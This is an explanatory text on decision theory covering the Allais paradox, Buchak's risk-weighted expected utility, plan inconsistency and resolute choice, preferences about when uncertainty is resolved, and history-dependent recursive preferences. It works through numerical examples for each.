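| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky million | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Eleven tickets | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
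| Ten tickets | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer Sure million to Risky million, and Ten tickets to Eleven tickets. No utility function fits both preferences. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth *a* and $5 million be worth *b*. Preferring Sure million requires

*a* > 0.10*b* + 0.89*a*, or 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*,

while preferring Ten tickets requires 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*. The independence axiom is what rules out the combination. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery you choose, so the axiom requires you to ignore them. If you do, the two choices are identical.

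We can try Broome's strategy here too. Someone who draws ticket 1 in Risky million has given up a guaranteed $1 million and may regret it bitterly, so perhaps that outcome is worse than winning nothing without that regret. How much worse it must be to explain the choices depends on the other utilities. Suppose $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2, and winning nothing with regret is worth −*d*. Risky million is then worth 1.09 − 0.01*d*, which is below 1 only if *d* is more than 9, so the regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. If $5 million is worth only 1.2, a *d* above 1 is enough. Regret can therefore explain the choices, but it has to be strong unless the extra $4 million adds little utility.

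The philosopher Lara Buchak leaves the outcomes alone and changes the averaging. Her rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, arranges the possible outcomes from worst to best. For three outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, the value of a gamble is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂) × [*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + *r*(*p*₃) × [*u*(*x*₃) − *u*(*x*₂)],

where *p*₂ is the chance of getting at least *x*₂, and *p*₃ the chance of getting *x*₃. The agent starts from the worst that can happen and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of getting it. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a half chance of an improvement only a quarter of its full weight.

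With that function and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, Risky million is worth

0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

Sure million is worth 1, so she takes it. Ten tickets is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and Eleven tickets is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so she takes Ten tickets. These are the choices Allais described, and the calculation does not involve regret. With the same utilities, an expected-utility maximizer would value Risky million at 1.09 and choose it.

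Each history still has its own utility under Buchak's rule, but its weight depends on how it ranks among the histories that might have happened instead. So we can no longer test whether an agent adds up her days by comparing gambles with the same odds on each day. Someone who just counts good days but uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² values an even chance of two good days or none at 0.5, and one good day for certain at 1.

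### Plans that come apart

An agent who weighs risks in this way can have trouble carrying out her own plans. Suppose she may play a game once or twice. Each play wins 10 or loses 4 with equal chances, and she adds up her results and uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². A single play is worth −4 + 0.5² × 14 = −0.5 to her, so by itself she would turn it down. But she can also plan to play once and play again only if she loses. She then ends up with 10 half of the time, 6 a quarter of the time and −8 a quarter of the time. The plan is worth

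−8 + 0.75² × 14 + 0.5² × 4 = 0.875,

so she starts, and let us say she loses. She is now at −4. If she considers only what can still happen, another play would lower her value to −4.5, so she stops. She would have stopped after a win too. She has therefore followed a plan that was worth −0.5 to her at the start, which is worse than never playing.

The table shows three ways to respond.

| Response | What she does | Value at the start |
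|---|---|---|
| Revise the plan at each step | Plays once and stops | −0.5 |
| Foresee the revision | Doesn't play | 0 |
| Stick to the plan | Plays, and plays again if she loses | 0.875 |

Peter Hammond used such failures to defend expected utility. He assumed that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, a rule that decision theorists call *consequentialism* (the word has a different meaning in ethics). He also assumed that a rational agent carries out the plans she makes, and showed that these assumptions together lead to expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson make explicit a further assumption, *reduction*, which requires an agent to value a plan exactly as she values a one-off gamble with the same outcomes and odds.

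According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think a rational agent foresees her revisions by working backwards from the last choice. In the game, this protects her from a loss but also prevents her from following the plan she liked best. She would pay up to 0.875 to anyone who could make her stick to that plan.

Edward McClennen argued that she can hold herself to her plan by resolute choice, as the ice-cream eater could, and play again because she decided to at the start. Machina's agent also plays again, but because she still wants to. On Machina's account, a risk that an agent has already run still counts, because she has borne it. After losing, she therefore goes on comparing whole plans, including the 50% chance of 10, even though she didn't win it, and she still prefers to play again.

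The mother has a better case than the agent for letting the past count, though an onlooker may think both are chasing their losses. What the agent missed in the first play can't be recovered, and it is hard to see why missing it should make the next gamble more attractive. In support of the mother, Bradley and Stefánsson consider a giver who can hand a good to one person or, at a small cost, toss a coin for it between two others. Once the coin has landed, she could avoid the cost by giving the good to the person who wasn't in the toss. But the two others benefited from having a real chance, and going back on the toss would destroy that benefit. This gives her a reason to keep her word at the moment of choice, and she can foresee that she will.

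The 2018 paper *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* questions whether these planning problems show any irrationality. It points out that an agent's attitude to a risky prospect may be one of the things she ultimately cares about, rather than just a guide to good outcomes. If so, showing that she ended up with worse outcomes doesn't establish that she chose badly. This reply suits someone who values having had a fair chance. It is less helpful to the player who stops after one game, because she rated that whole course of action, including its risk, below doing nothing.

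People differ in how they handle such situations. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* reports an experiment in which people twice divided a sum of money without knowing the odds of what would happen next. The researchers could sort participants into those who revised their plans, those who foresaw that they would revise them, those who stuck to their plans and those who maximized expected utility. A significant proportion showed no inconsistency over time.

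An agent can also abandon its plans when no risk is involved. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, a payment of 16 due on Tuesday is worth 8 to the agent and a payment of 30 due on Wednesday is worth 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth only 15, so it takes the 16. The agent could prevent this by changing its rule so that it always counts days from Monday. On Tuesday it would then still compare 8 with 10, and it would wait. This resembles Machina's solution, because in both cases the later choice depends on a fact about the past that a forward-looking agent would ignore.

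### Learning early or late

Bradley and Stefánsson treat Allais's choices differently from the mother's. Suppose you learn whether the ticket is one of 12 to 100 before you choose. If it isn't, both of Allais's problems leave you with the same decision, between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. They argue that someone who wants to eliminate risk or regret should take the certain million in both problems. She should expect to do so from the start, even though she prefers Ten tickets when she has to choose before learning anything. Her plans then hold together, but she has given up reduction, because her preference depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. (The agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would gamble in both problems instead, since (10/11)² × 2 is about 1.65.)

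David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory of such preferences in 1978. For example, suppose a traveller has two days left. The first day is worth 9 for certain, and the second is worth 16 or 0 with equal chances. She can't change the result, but she can choose whether to hear it before the first day or on the second. She adds the values of the two days, and she values an uncertain amount by averaging the square roots of the possible amounts and squaring that average.

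If she hears late, the second day is worth (½ × 4 + ½ × 0)² = 4 to her beforehand, so the trip is worth 9 + 4 = 13. If she hears early, the trip will be worth either 25 or 9 once she knows, so beforehand it is worth (½ × 5 + ½ × 3)² = 16. She therefore prefers to hear early, even though the days and the odds are the same. An agent who averages path utilities must be indifferent to when she hears, unless the history includes the time of hearing.

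Other ways of combining the days favour hearing late. Suppose someone averages uncertain amounts in the ordinary way but combines the two days by adding their square roots and squaring the sum. Hearing early gives her 49 or 9, an average of 29. If she hears late, the second day is worth 8 beforehand, so the trip is worth (3 + √8)², or about 34. She prefers to hear late because she dislikes an uneven trip more than she dislikes risk.

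Neither traveller will abandon a plan, because each works out today's value from the values she will have tomorrow. The mother cares about timing for a different reason. The toss can be fair only if she decides which child gets the treat on heads before she sees how the coin lands.

### How much of the past to remember

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how an agent can plan when her tastes and her attitude to risk depend on everything that has happened so far. His model has a fixed last period and a finite set of physical states. He shows that under certain axioms we can compute the value of a plan one step at a time:

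value now = *W*(history, consumption now, *M*(history, values next period)).

The function *M* turns the uncertain values of the next period into a single number, and *W* combines that number with what the agent consumes now. Both can depend on the history. The travellers in the previous example use particular choices of *W* and *M*, and Buchak's rule can also serve as *M*.

A history soon becomes too long to plan with, so Haskell groups histories whose differences no longer matter to the agent. Two histories belong together if they end in the same physical state, if the agent values every possible continuation equally after either, and if they still belong together after any further step added to both. Suppose a diner enjoys a meal according to how far its quality exceeds her standard, and each meal moves her standard halfway towards its own quality. If her standard starts at 8, a meal of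 4 lowers it to 6 and a meal of 10 then raises it back to 8. Two meals of 8 also leave it at 8, so she doesn't need to remember which pair of meals she had.

Haskell proves that these groups form the smallest memory that, together with the physical state, allows step-by-step evaluation. He also proves that working backwards from the last period, using only the physical state and this memory, finds a plan at least as good as any based on the full history. This requires the agent's options to depend only on the physical state and the memory, and to meet technical conditions such as continuity. Reward machines require a designer to choose what to remember, whereas Haskell derives the memory from the preferences themselves, though it isn't guaranteed to be small.

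The same memory can affect both *W* and *M*, which makes behaviour hard to interpret. In one of Haskell's examples, recent disasters make a person anxious. The anxiety is unpleasant in itself and also raises the probability she gives to another disaster. If she avoids risks, we may not be able to tell how much is due to her beliefs and how much to the unpleasantness. Haskell gives further conditions under which the two can be separated.

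One of the axioms already requires the agent to stick to her plan, so the theorems don't show how she can do so. Under this axiom, if she will prefer one continuation to another whatever happens next, she must prefer it now. The player who quits after one game violates the axiom. If she applied Buchak's rule one step at a time, as Haskell's formula does, she would satisfy the axiom but never start playing.

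His histories also record only what happened. Machina's player cares about a win she didn't get, and the mother cares that Benjamin would have had the treat if the coin had landed tails. The model could fit either of them only if its description of the state included the branch that didn't happen.
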